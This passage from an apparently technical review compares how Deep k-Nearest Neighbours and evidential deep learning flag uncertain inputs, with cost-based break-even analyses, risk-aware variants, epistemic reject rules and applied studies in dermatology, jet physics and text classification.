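The expected probability of class k is (α_k + g × q_k) / (S + g), where S is the sum of the α parameters. When g = 1 and each q_k equals α_k/S, the mixture is the ordinary Dirichlet distribution, so standard EDL is a special case.

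With two classes, an ordinary Dirichlet distribution with parameters (20, 20) and a flexible one with α = (1, 1), g = 38 and equal weights both give each class an expected probability of 0.5. The variance of the class probabilities, which the paper uses as epistemic uncertainty, is 0.01 for the ordinary distribution and 0.45 for the flexible one. Chow's rule, applied to the expected probability, therefore gives the same decision for both, but a threshold on the variance may flag only the flexible one.

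Yoon and Kim trained EDL and Flexible EDL on clean MNIST digits mixed with deliberately ambiguous ones, and used FashionMNIST's clothing images as OOD data. EDL gave some clean digits high uncertainty, and its scores for ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with its scores for clothing. Flexible EDL separated the three groups much better. The high scores on clean digits are further evidence that EDL can assign too much uncertainty to easy inputs.

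But the comparison does not prove that the fixed Dirichlet form causes the problem, because Flexible EDL also uses exponential evidence and replaces the KL penalty with the squared difference between the weights q and the label. In Chen and colleagues' plots, extreme uncertainty on ordinary images largely disappeared when they dropped the penalty from a network that already had the other two changes and still used an ordinary Dirichlet distribution. A fair test of the mixture's benefit would compare it with an ordinary Dirichlet network without the penalty.

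### Nearest neighbours and thresholds for each input

The method kNN-UE uses both the labels of an input's neighbours, as DkNN does, and their distances from it, as Sun and colleagues' score does. It can therefore lower confidence in its predictions for ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones.

Thresholds need resetting when a method has two reasons to flag an input. Suppose a user flags any input that fails either a label check or a distance check, and each check flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Together they flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much they overlap. Unless both flag the same inputs, the user must loosen at least one check to keep the total at 5%. Combining the checks into one score and calibrating that score avoids this increase, but it reduces false alarms only if the combined score ranks inputs better than the separate scores do.

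Proximity-based evidence retrieval, proposed in September 2025, replaces the single global threshold with one for each input. If L and c are the same for every input, Chow's rule applies the same cut-off to the true probability of a correct answer. Separate thresholds can then help only when the same score corresponds to different true probabilities for different inputs.

Rare classes in DkNN are such a case, because even clear examples of them can get low credibility. Suppose 20 of 1,000 traffic signs are of a rare type and the classifier gets 19 of them right. A global threshold that flags all 20 sends 19 correct answers for review to prevent one error, which is worthwhile only if L/c is above 20. Comparing each sign with similar ones could avoid flagging most of the 19.

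The comparison needs enough similar examples. With only ten, the system has the same 9.1% flag rate as DkNN with ten calibration examples, even if it flags only inputs that look odder than all ten. Lowering the rate to 5% takes at least 19 examples. Setting a threshold for each input can therefore increase the number of reviews where data is scarce, which is also where a global threshold tends to work worst.

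### Calibrating evidential scores

Evidential conformal prediction keeps EDL's quantities but uses calibration data to choose the cut-off. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (Karimi and Samavi, 2024) uses it to return a set of labels for each image.

The method computes vacuity u as EDL does and divides it among the labels according to their base rates, so with ten equally likely classes and u = 0.2, each label gets 0.02. It then uses these shares and the expected probabilities to compute a nonconformity score for each label, which combines how much information is still missing with how useful the prediction is. The score should be lowest for the true label.

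As in other conformal methods, the cut-off comes from the true labels' scores on the calibration set. If a different prior weight or penalty raised every score by the same amount, the cut-off would rise by that amount too, and the prediction sets would not change. Overstating uncertainty equally for all inputs and labels therefore cannot make the sets larger, though a poor ranking of labels still can.

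Karimi and Samavi report that their method produced smaller prediction sets than three leading conformal methods. They also report that the sets were larger for harder images and included the true label about as often as intended. EDL's quantities can therefore rank labels well even if their values are badly scaled.

The guarantee does not limit how many inputs a user flags. Suppose the user flags every input whose set has two or more labels, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and any one-label set contains the classifier's own answer. If the sets must contain the true label 99% of the time, at least 9% of the sets need more than one label. A 90% target could be met with one label in every set. The user chooses the target, and a very high one leads to many flags even when L/c is small.

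### The principle behind EDL

Chen and colleagues also compared softmax with their simplified EDL, which keeps the expected-probability formula but omits the variance term and KL penalty. All four networks in the table used squared error on CIFAR-10.

| How the network computes class probabilities | Accuracy | Ordinary against OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.1% | 81.3 |
| Softplus in place of the exponential function | 90.1% | 83.5 |
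| Exponential function with w added | 89.8% | 82.4 |
| Softplus with w added | 90.1% | 85.5 |

Letting the total evidence affect the probabilities improved OOD detection without reducing accuracy. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 84.5 on the same test, slightly less than the single stripped-down network. The last row should have been worse than the first if EDL's basic idea made it harder to tell good answers from unfamiliar inputs.

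EDL's extreme uncertainty on ordinary images seems to come more from its default settings than from the principle of learning evidence. The KL penalty is the best-supported cause, and a prior weight of K lowers the expected probabilities further when there are many classes. Whether this leads to unnecessary flags depends on the threshold. Calibration can correct uncertainty that is too high across all inputs. But if the penalty leaves some clear images with less evidence than unfamiliar ones, no single threshold on vacuity can accept those clear images and flag the unfamiliar ones. The developer then has to retrain the network with a weaker penalty or use a different score.

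## Experiments that put a price on errors and on flags

Experiments on DkNN and EDL usually report how uncertain each method is or how many inputs it flags. To show that a method flags too many, an experiment also needs values for L, the loss from a wrong answer, and c, the loss from a flag. Five differently worded searches found no study that compares DkNN with EDL under stated values of L and c. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

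Researchers seldom use costs when they compare ways of flagging inputs. Pugnana et al. (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, tested 18 methods on 44 datasets. Their measures included coverage, the error rate on accepted inputs and performance on OOD inputs. They found no clear winner and concluded that the best method depends on what the user wants. Ruggieri and Pugnana point out that the flag cost is hard to set because it depends heavily on the context. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) mentions recent critics who prefer summarising a method's performance over many thresholds to judging it at one. Such a summary is useful when nobody knows the costs, but it includes thresholds that a user with low L/c would never choose.

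### A break-even example

Suppose a user sets DkNN's credibility threshold at 0.05, which flags about 5% of ordinary inputs if few scores tie. DkNN was 99.1% accurate on MNIST in Papernot and McDaniel's test, so 10,000 images would produce about 500 flags and 90 wrong answers. In the best case, the flags include all 90 wrong answers. If each flag carries a loss of c and each wrong answer acted on carries a loss of L, the total loss is 500c with flagging and 90L without it. Flagging therefore reduces the total loss only if L/c is above 500/90, or about 5.6.

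The break-even ratio is the number of flags divided by the number of wrong answers among them. The table lists this ratio for DkNN's three original datasets at 500 flags per 10,000 images.

| Dataset | Wrong answers | Best case | Half the wrong answers missed | Half the flags on right answers | Flags at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 5.6 | 11.1 | Not possible | 111 |
| GTSRB | 640 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 16 |
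| SVHN | 910 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |

On MNIST, at least 82% of the flags fall on correct answers, no matter how good the score is. On SVHN, every flag could prevent an error. If it did, flagging would be worthwhile whenever an error was worse than a flag.

The MNIST result has little to do with DkNN itself, because a fixed flag rate becomes wasteful more easily as any classifier gets more accurate. The plain network under DkNN makes 80 mistakes per 10,000 images, so flagging 5% of images by softmax confidence has a best-case break-even of 6.3. EDL made about 70 mistakes in its original MNIST test, which gives 7.1 at the same flag rate.

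A flag rate that does better than never flagging may still be too high or too low. If the 90 wrong answers on MNIST were the 90 least credible, flagging only those would prevent every error, and the other 410 flags would be unnecessary even at L/c = 100. On SVHN, the same 5% flag rate leaves at least 410 wrong answers unflagged, so it may be too low when mistakes do serious harm.

### Changing the threshold with the costs

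In practice, some wrong answers have high credibility. The next table, again illustrative, assumes a spread of credibility for the 90 wrong answers on MNIST. Each flag adds 1 to the total penalty.

| Inputs flagged | Wrong answers caught | Total cost, L = 2 | Total cost, L = 10 | Total cost, L = 20 | Total cost, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 180 | 900 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 45 | 190 | 550 | 1,000 | 4,600 |
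| 5% | 70 | 540 | 700 | 900 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 80 | 1,020 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Each of the four flag rates has the lowest total cost at one value of L. At L = 10, flagging 5% costs less than never flagging, but it is over-conservative because flagging 1% costs 150 less. Going from 1% to 5% adds 400 flags and catches 25 more errors, which lowers the total cost only when L/c is above 16.

The same thing happens with any method that keeps its threshold fixed. If it flags F inputs and W of them have wrong answers, it costs F × c − W × L more than never flagging. As L falls towards c, this approaches (F − W) × c, the cost of the false alarms. Any threshold that produces false alarms therefore becomes over-conservative before L reaches c. So the second half of the claim, that the excess is worst when mistakes do little harm, is true of DkNN and EDL at fixed thresholds, but equally true of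 softmax confidence.

The pattern reverses if the user chooses the best threshold for each L/c. Let E be the number of wrong answers before any flagging. A perfect score would flag exactly those inputs, for a cost of E × c. With a real score, the user's cost need not exceed E × L, because the user can turn flagging off. The avoidable cost is therefore at most E × (L − c), which shrinks to zero as L approaches c. On the 10,000 MNIST images, it is at most 810 when L = 10 and 90 when L = 2.

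A poor ranking then shows up mainly as missed errors. If a better score caught 60 wrong answers instead of 45 in the first 1% of inputs it flagged, flagging 1% at L = 10 would cost 400 with the better score and 550 with the weaker one. At L = 2, the weaker score would lead to fewer flags, because its user would do best by flagging nothing, at a cost of 180, while the user of the better score should still flag 1%, at a cost of 160.

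When L/c is very low, methods should flag few inputs, so the choice between them depends mostly on accuracy. DkNN makes 10 more mistakes than the plain network on 10,000 MNIST images and 30 fewer on 10,000 SVHN images. With flagging turned off and L = 2, DkNN's total penalty is therefore 20 higher on MNIST and 60 lower on SVHN.

Choosing the threshold this way requires knowing which predictions are wrong. At an error rate of 0.9%, DkNN's calibration set of 750 MNIST images should yield about seven errors, too few to tell whether the best flag rate is 1% or 3%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) advises users to set the threshold only from the false alarms on validation data, because the inputs that cause trouble in use are unknown or unlike the known ones. This is practical, but a user who picks a standard false alarm rate such as 5% will get the same threshold however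 serious the mistakes are.

*SIFT* (2026) does adjust the flag rate to the costs, but for a different task: detecting when a language model's written reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer. The analysis sets separate costs for a missed case, a false accusation and a review by a person, and assumes that 40% of the reasoning is unfaithful. Sending 40% to 50% of cases for review is best when missed cases have a very high cost. The paper presents this as a guide for matching the flag rate to each user's costs.

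A detector that flags many inputs has to be compared with other detectors as well as with never flagging. The analysis gives SIFT an error rate of 15.2% on the half of cases it accepts, and another detector an error rate of 5.8% with no flags. Per 1,000 cases, SIFT would flag 500 and make 76 errors, while the other detector would flag none and make 58 errors. If both rates described the same cases and all errors were equally serious, the detector without flags would do better at any L/c. But SIFT's figure is certified, and certified figures are usually upper limits, so its real error rate may be lower.

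### When some mistakes are worse than others

With a single value of L, every wrong answer counts equally. Two papers extend EDL to cases where this is unrealistic, using a risk matrix, a table of how serious it is to mistake each class for another. *Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers* (Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach, and *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) developed it further.

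Both papers use the same two penalty matrices. On MNIST, the penalty for reading a digit as a larger one is the square of the difference, and the penalty for reading it as a smaller one is the difference itself. Reading a 3 as an 8 has a penalty of 25, while reading an 8 as a 3 has a penalty of 5. The 2024 paper compares this to bidding at an auction, where overvaluing an item can lose far more money than undervaluing it. On CIFAR-10, the penalty is 1 for mistaking one animal for another or one vehicle for another, 10 for mistaking an animal for a vehicle, and 50 for mistaking a vehicle for an animal.

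With such costs, the most probable label may not be the best answer. Suppose a picture has a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a truck. Answering "cat" has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15, and answering "truck" has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

This differs from assigning a penalty to a flag, but the two affect each other. If the penalty for a flag is 10, a user who will act only on the most probable label should flag the picture, because 15 is more than 10, but a user who can answer "truck" should not, because 7 is less than 10. Choosing mistakes with smaller penalties therefore justifies fewer flags.

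### Pignistic probabilities

The extended versions of EDL choose labels by pignistic probability, a term from decision theory for the probability that a rational agent who must choose will pick a given option. This probability reflects both the agent's uncertainty and how bad a wrong choice would be.

Ordinary EDL adds 1 to the evidence for each class. The risk-aware versions replace these 1s with prior counts γ₁, …, γ_K, which the network computes separately for each input. The counts are positive and still add up to K. The expected pignistic probability of class k is

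(e_k + γ_k) / S

where S is the total evidence plus K, as before. Training lowers the average cost by moving the prior counts towards labels that would be cheap mistakes. Since the expected cost is a weighted sum of the counts, the best choice for a given input is to put nearly all of them on the label with the lowest expected cost.

In the earlier picture example, there are ten classes and nearly all ten prior counts are on "truck". If the evidence for "cat" is 40, the pignistic probabilities are about 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "truck", so the network still predicts "cat". If the evidence is only 5, they are about 0.33 and 0.67, and the prediction changes to "truck". When only one class has evidence, the prior counts can change the prediction only if that evidence is below K, meaning vacuity is above 0.5.

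Because the prior counts always add up to K, moving them between classes does not change S or the vacuity u. If the evidence stays the same, a threshold on u therefore flags the same inputs as before, but a threshold on the top probability may flag different ones. In the example with evidence of 5, ordinary EDL gives "cat" a probability of 0.40, so Chow's rule would flag the answer when L/c is above 1.7. The pignistic probability of "truck" is 0.67, which would raise that limit to 3. But this probability is higher because a mistake would do less harm, not because the answer is more likely to be right, so it should not be used in Chow's rule.

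### What the risk-aware tests found

The 2024 paper compares three risk-aware versions of EDL. riskEDL, which follows the 2021 method, trains the whole network together and adds a penalty on evidence and prior counts for costly wrong labels. EDL(p) first trains an ordinary EDL network, then freezes it and trains only the prior counts. EDL(pg) does the same without access to the cost matrix. It tries one label for each training image and learns from the cost of that choice, as a deployed system might have to.

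All the networks were versions of LeNet. The cost-sensitive baseline is a softmax network whose loss includes the risk matrix.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST cost | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 9.23 | 72.1% | 11.39 |
| Cost-sensitive softmax | 99.35% | 7.47 | 72.3% | 4.92 |
| EDL | 99.3% | 7.91 | 72.8% | 10.37 |
| riskEDL | 99.3% | 3.37 | 73.0% | 3.07 |
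| EDL(p) | 99.32% | 2.92 | 72.4% | 2.58 |
| EDL(pg) | 99.28% | 3.02 | 73.6% | 2.85 |

The risk-aware versions reduced the cost by at least 55% on MNIST and 38% on CIFAR-10 compared with cost-sensitive softmax, and accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary EDL had a higher cost than cost-sensitive softmax on both datasets, as expected, because it was trained without the matrix.

The MNIST costs must be averages over the misclassified images. The worst possible mistake, reading a 0 as a 9, has a cost of 81, so even if riskEDL's roughly 70 mistakes were all of this kind, the average over all 10,000 images would be only 0.57. With so few errors, chance has a large effect. A single 0 read as a 9 adds more than 1 to the average, and four would account for the whole gap between riskEDL and cost-sensitive softmax. The CIFAR-10 averages cover about 2,700 errors each, so chance affects them much less.

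In 2021, Sensoy and colleagues had found that cost fell by 42% on MNIST, 43% on FashionMNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10, compared with a different cost-sensitive method. The percentages should not be compared between papers. With the same CIFAR-10 cost matrix and an accuracy of about 72% to 73%, the ordinary softmax network had a cost of 5.8 in the 2021 paper and 11.39 in the 2024 one.

The cost matrices have no entry for a flag, so the cost figures do not show whether EDL flags too much. They do suggest that a threshold can become too strict when mistakes become less costly. Suppose a vacuity threshold flags 200 MNIST images, 35 of them misclassified at the average cost. With ordinary EDL, flagging them avoids a cost of 35 × 7.91 = 277, which is worthwhile if each flag costs less than about 1.4. EDL(p) leaves the vacuity unchanged and flags the same 200 images, but its mistakes cost 2.92 on average,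 so flagging avoids a cost of only about 102 and is worthwhile only if each flag costs less than about 0.5. At a flag cost of 1, the threshold is therefore too strict for EDL(p) but not for ordinary EDL.

The same tools can set a penalty for flags. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* connects rejection, or flagging, to cost-sensitive classification. With two classes and c/L = 0.2, one classifier can learn to answer "yes" only when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, and another to answer "no" only when it is below 0.2. The system flags an input when neither classifier gives an answer. Nobody appears to have combined this approach with risk-aware EDL.

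### How well EDL separates right answers from wrong ones

Once the user has adjusted the threshold, the total penalty for errors and flags depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Both papers give evidence on this. The 2021 tests used the entropy of the class probabilities to detect misclassified images.

| Method | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, FashionMNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
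|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.945 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| EDL | 0.979 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Risk-aware EDL | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

EDL ranked errors better than softmax on all three datasets. This is some evidence that its flags are not inherently more wasteful than softmax's, but the networks were small, and EDL did worse than softmax in Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark.

The 2024 paper fine-tuned pretrained softmax networks for ten epochs with EDL's loss. The next table gives the average entropy as a share of its maximum, derived from the areas that Sensoy and colleagues published.

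| Dataset | Right answers, before | Right answers, after | Wrong answers, before | Wrong answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 22.4% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.1% | 19.9% | 36.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | 18.5% | 18.1% | 39.9% | 64.3% |

Entropy rose sharply on wrong answers and little or not at all on right ones, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. If EDL's loss made networks more uncertain about everything, entropy on right and wrong answers would have risen together.

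The averages also put bounds on the false alarms and caught errors at a given threshold. Suppose the user of the CIFAR-10 network flags every image with at least half the maximum entropy. At most 9.4% of right answers and at least 25% of wrong ones would be flagged. Per 10,000 images, that is no more than 891 false alarms and no fewer than 130 errors caught, so flagging is worthwhile once L/c is above 7.9, even in the worst case. The real break-even is probably much lower, but the paper doesn't give the counts needed to calculate it.

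### Flagging only what more data could settle

Chow's rule does not distinguish between flagging an ambiguous input and flagging an unfamiliar one with the same chance of error. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) propose a rule that flags an input only when the model has seen too little relevant data. The rule flags an input when its expected regret is greater than the penalty for a flag. Regret is the extra loss from using the trained model instead of the best possible one, which knows the true probabilities.

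They split the expected loss on an input into two parts:

T = A + E

T is the expected loss of the trained model's answer, A is the expected loss of the best possible model's answer, and E is the expected regret. Chow's rule, applied to what the model has learned from limited data, compares T with the flag cost, while the epistemic rule compares E with the flag cost.

A scrawl between a 4 and a 9 may resemble thousands of training examples, half labelled 4 and half labelled 9. Every plausible model then gives each digit a probability of 0.5, so T is 0.5 × L and E is zero. For an unfamiliar mark, half the plausible models may give 0.9 to a 4 and the other half 0.9 to a 9. The average probability is again 0.5, so T is again 0.5 × L, but the best possible model would be wrong only 10% of the time, so E is 0.4 × L. Chow's rule flags both inputs when L/c is above 2. The epistemic rule flags the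 mark when L/c is above 2.5 and never flags the scrawl.

The two rules rest on different assumptions about what happens after a flag. The epistemic rule flags an input when T − A is greater than c, or equivalently when T is greater than c + A. Chow's reasoning would give this rule if every flagged input went to an expert who charged c and made as many mistakes as the best possible model. That assumption is reasonable when a reviewer sees only the same scrawl as the model, in which case flagging it achieves nothing. If a doctor can order another test that settles an ambiguous scan, a fixed flag cost is more realistic, and the epistemic rule flags too few inputs.

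Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a number instead of a class, trained on ten examples. The data is so noisy that a rule based on T, with a penalty of 2 per flag, flags at least 86% of inputs. These include inputs at the centre of the training data, where the noise alone gives an expected squared error of 2.66. The epistemic rule, with a penalty of 1 per flag, accepts inputs at the centre because ten examples reduce the regret there to about 0.3. Accepting the inputs that the rule based on T flags would give an average loss above 2, so its high flag rate is not over-conservative under its own penalty.

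Franc and Paplham then tested the rules on simulated curves, with 3,000 trials for each size of training set. The epistemic rule had the lowest average regret on accepted inputs at every size. The rule based on T did almost as well with little data, when most of the uncertainty was epistemic, but fell behind as the training set grew. The result confirms the theory but is weak evidence for using the rule in practice, because the test measured success by regret, which the epistemic rule is designed to minimise, and the model was simple enough to calculate every quantity exactly. They leave real tasks to future work and did not test DkNN or EDL.

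By the epistemic standard, both methods flag some inputs that they should accept. More training examples of the same kind would not raise DkNN's low credibility for the familiar scrawl. In the earlier two-class calculation, EDL's original penalty limited the evidence for such an input to 0.12 per class. If a user treated the resulting Dirichlet distribution as correct, the expected regret would be 0.24 × L, almost the same as the 0.25 × L for a distribution with no evidence. The epistemic rule would flag the input whenever L/c was above 4.2, although its true regret is zero.

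A test based on Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance would accept the scrawl, as the epistemic rule requires. But the distance doesn't measure regret, so the user would still need data to find the distance at which the expected regret equals the cost of a flag.

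## Studies in medicine, physics and language

In applied work, a flag can take up a dermatologist's time or lead a physicist to throw away a measurement. Each study shows how a method behaved on one task, with its own network and any threshold it used, so it can't establish a general tendency of DkNN or EDL. Many applied studies set no threshold, so they don't directly show whether either method flags too many inputs, though some show how far a method's scores are from the actual probability of a correct answer.

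### Referring skin lesions to a specialist

Jafaridarabjerdi and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, used EDL to recommend whether a skin lesion needs a biopsy. Each of their 10,010 records combines a close-up photograph with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The system refers the most uncertain cases to a specialist. In tests, it gave the correct recommendation for 92.4% of lesions and marked 89.5% of low-quality or ambiguous images for expert review.

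The second figure is a detection rate for difficult images. It doesn't include how many clear images the system flagged, so it doesn't show whether EDL sends too many cases to a specialist.

How many referrals are worthwhile depends on the kind of mistake they prevent. About 195 of every 1,000 lesions in the data needed a biopsy, and the system detected 92.4% of those. If the test cases had the same mix, it missed about 15 such lesions per 1,000 cases and recommended about 61 needless biopsies. If a needless biopsy is twice as bad as a referral, preventing all 61 would justify at most 122 referrals, so 200 referrals that prevented nothing else would do more harm than good. If a missed lesion is 50 times as bad as a referral, catching five of the missed lesions would justify all 200.

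### How many cases people review

Figures for the share of cases that EDL systems refer to experts are hard to find, and a brief search found none for DkNN. Systems that use other methods give some idea of what is usual. *CLIN-LLM* (2026) describes a system that predicts diseases from written symptoms and measures uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. The system flagged about 18% of test cases for expert review, using a threshold set on validation data.

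In *AdaSwitch3D* (2026), a paper on outlining breast tumours in MRI scans, the developers chose the threshold so that 20% of validation cases would go to a person. They state that they aimed for a certain review workload, not for catching a certain share of failures. The 20% may therefore reflect how much work they thought reviewers could accept rather than anything about the uncertainty score, and nothing ties that amount of work to L/c.

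*AI-Assisted Nutrition Estimation and Exercise Support for Integrated Lifestyle Management* (2026), about a tool for people with diabetes, contains the wording closest to the claim. The tool's developers used conformal prediction to return a set of labels, drawn from 40 categories, for each photograph. They chose a 90% target because targets of 95% or 99% gave "overly conservative" sets. But the tool uses softmax probabilities, not DkNN or EDL, and the complaint is about the size of the label sets at targets the developers could choose.

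### Uncertainty on skin and blood images

Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran (2023) compared EDL with Monte Carlo dropout and conformal prediction in *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification*. They used two sets of skin images, HAM10000 and Dermofit, with seven classes each, and a set of blood-cell images with eight classes. All three methods started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The dropout version ran 1,000 times per image, and the conformal version used 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target.

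Fayyad and colleagues compared the average uncertainty of right and wrong answers, but did not set a threshold for flagging inputs or report the share flagged. The last column shows the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference relative to spread |
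|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, dropout | 85.8% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| HAM10000, EDL | 85.7% | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| HAM10000, conformal | 86.7% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| Dermofit, dropout | 75.2% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Dermofit, EDL | 70.4% | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| Dermofit, conformal | 72.7% | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| Blood cells, dropout | 98.0% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| Blood cells, EDL | 98.2% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
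| Blood cells, conformal | 98.6% | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.9 |

Fayyad and colleagues preferred conformal prediction because it gave high uncertainty to most wrong answers, but it also gave fairly high uncertainty to right ones. Relative to the spread in uncertainty, dropout separated right from wrong answers best on two datasets and EDL did so on the third, although the dropout figures are approximate because of rounding.

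The blood-cell result is the clearest sign of underconfidence in EDL on a real task. The network was right 98.2% of the time, but its average uncertainty on right answers was 0.42. If that figure is vacuity, as the paper's formulas suggest, the average expected probability of the top class for those answers was at most 0.63.

Applying Chow's rule to these probabilities would have flagged almost everything. If a mistake is five times as bad as a flag (L/c = 5), the cut-off is 0.8, which an eight-class network can reach only if vacuity is below 0.23. The standard deviation was 0.06, so roughly 90% or more of the correct answers must have fallen below the cut-off, whatever the shape of the distribution. Per 1,000 images, flagging those answers would give a total loss of about 880c, where c is the loss from one flag, compared with about 90c for never flagging. EDL would therefore be badly over-conservative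 here, even at this ratio.

Fayyad and colleagues did not use EDL in this way. A threshold set on calibration data would avoid most of the damage, but one borrowed from another task would not. For example, a vacuity threshold of 0.3 lies between the averages for right and wrong answers on HAM10000, but on the blood cells it would flag at least about 80% of right answers. The scores also depend on the network. On HAM10000, the average vacuity for wrong answers rose from 0.51 with ResNet-18 to 0.73 with ResNet-50 and 0.87 with VGG-11, an older 11-layer design.

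The level of a conformal uncertainty score means little by itself, because it depends on the rule used to build the label sets. On HAM10000, the sets held an average of 2.84 labels when the network was right and 5.54 when it was wrong. Dividing these averages by the seven classes gives 0.41 and 0.79, which match the reported uncertainties almost exactly. When Fayyad and colleagues switched to a rule that discourages large sets, the averages fell to 1.19 and 2.35 labels, or 0.17 and 0.34 on the same scale, though the network's answers did not change.

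They also tested the HAM10000 networks on Dermofit images, which show the same seven types of lesion but come from different cameras and clinics. In the text, conformal prediction ranks first and dropout last, but the table lists an average uncertainty of 0.86 for dropout and 0.08 for conformal prediction, so those two values are probably swapped. EDL's average was 0.51, the same as for its wrong answers on HAM10000. Without the networks' accuracy on the Dermofit images, we can't tell how many flags at that level would be false alarms.

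### Particle jets and the strength of the penalty

Proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists want to identify the kind of particle that started each jet. In *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification*, Khot, Wang and colleagues (2025) used EDL to train a network for this task on three sets of simulated jets: TopData, with two classes; JetNet, with five; and JetClass, with ten. The network uses data on individual particles and pairs of particles, and has fewer than 100,000 parameters.

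They varied the maximum weight of the KL penalty, which discourages evidence for wrong classes, and compared EDL with an ensemble of ten networks and with ten dropout runs. Each cell gives accuracy, then the AUROC for telling misclassified jets from correctly classified ones.

| Method | TopData | JetNet | JetClass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL, no penalty | 93.7%, 0.723 | 80.3%, 0.550 | 79.4%, 0.602 |
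| EDL, weight 0.1 | 93.7%, 0.902 | 79.9%, 0.811 | 79.2%, 0.842 |
| EDL, weight 1 | 93.7%, 0.904 | 79.0%, 0.822 | 77.6%, 0.847 |
| Ensemble | 93.7%, 0.890 | 80.6%, 0.772 | 80.5%, 0.782 |
| Dropout | 93.3%, 0.887 | 79.7%, 0.743 | 79.3%, 0.745 |

A small penalty made vacuity much better at ranking inputs by how likely the model was to be wrong. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 1 hardly improved the ranking further, but it lowered accuracy on JetClass by 1.6 percentage points and gave most JetClass jets high uncertainty, with a large peak near the maximum of 1. A fixed threshold on vacuity would therefore flag far more correct answers at the higher weight.

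Khot and colleagues write that a larger penalty makes the model "more conservative", meaning that it gets better at marking misclassified jets but worse at classifying jets. This is different from flagging too many. They used a vacuity threshold of 0.8 to pick out misclassified jets for their plots but did not report what share of all jets it would discard, so the experiment doesn't show whether EDL flags too many. They recommend a small penalty for most uses, which also suits a low L/c, where accuracy matters most.

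Khot and colleagues also scored uncertainty by adding up the standard deviations of the class probabilities under each Dirichlet distribution. The penalty matters much less with this score. Without the penalty, its AUROC was 0.894 on TopData, 0.792 on JetNet and 0.816 on JetClass. The unpenalised networks had learned which answers were doubtful, but vacuity didn't show this because it doesn't depend on how the evidence is divided among the classes.

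Once it had a penalty, EDL ranked errors better than the ensemble and dropout on all three datasets, and it needed about a tenth of their computing time per jet. The comparison may favour EDL because, according to their preprint, Khot and colleagues scored both rivals by the largest standard deviation of any class probability across the ten predictions. This score is low when ten networks give a jet similarly ambiguous probabilities, even though the answer may well be wrong. Comparing EDL with the ensemble's average softmax confidence would have been a harder test.

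Most of the correctly classified jets with high uncertainty, which would be false alarms if flagged, came from quarks and gluons. These two produce such similar jets that many analyses treat them as one class. A physicist who discarded uncertain jets would lose mainly quark and gluon jets, so the remaining sample would overstate the share of heavier particles. Many of these flags would be unnecessary in an analysis that doesn't need to tell quarks from gluons, because confusing the two does little harm.

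Khot and colleagues also left some classes out of JetNet's training data and measured how well uncertainty picked them out as OOD.

| Method | Top quarks left out | W and Z bosons left out | All three left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL, no penalty | 0.380 | 0.824 | 0.386 |
| EDL, weight 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.713 |
| EDL, weight 1 | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.690 |
| Ensemble | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Dropout | 0.656 | 0.717 | 0.693 |

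An AUROC below 0.5 means that unfamiliar jets tended to get lower uncertainty than familiar ones. The penalty corrected this in two cases and weakened detection in the third. The ensemble did better than penalised EDL throughout. Its accuracy and AUROC are identical in the last two columns, which may be a copying error.

EDL gave familiar quark and gluon jets about as much uncertainty as unfamiliar ones. Any threshold low enough to catch most new particles would therefore also flag many ordinary jets. The fault is in how EDL ranks jets by uncertainty, so calibration can't remove it. More data of the same kind may not help either, since Khot and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty stayed constant as they enlarged the TopData training set.

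### Neighbours of a sentence

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* applied DkNN to six text tasks, including classifying film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On each task, DkNN with 75 neighbours per layer was at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the softmax classifier. It measured uncertainty by the share of neighbours that belonged to the predicted class.

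The experiments measured a word's importance by removing it from a film review and recording how much the neighbours' agreement fell. This method highlighted an average of 3.65 of the roughly 20 words in a review, compared with 5.79 when softmax confidence was used instead. Another test used 66 positive reviews in which "terribly" came before a word of praise, as in "terribly impressive". Softmax confidence nearly always ranked "terribly" among the two most negative words in the review, while its average rank was 7.9 with neighbour agreement.

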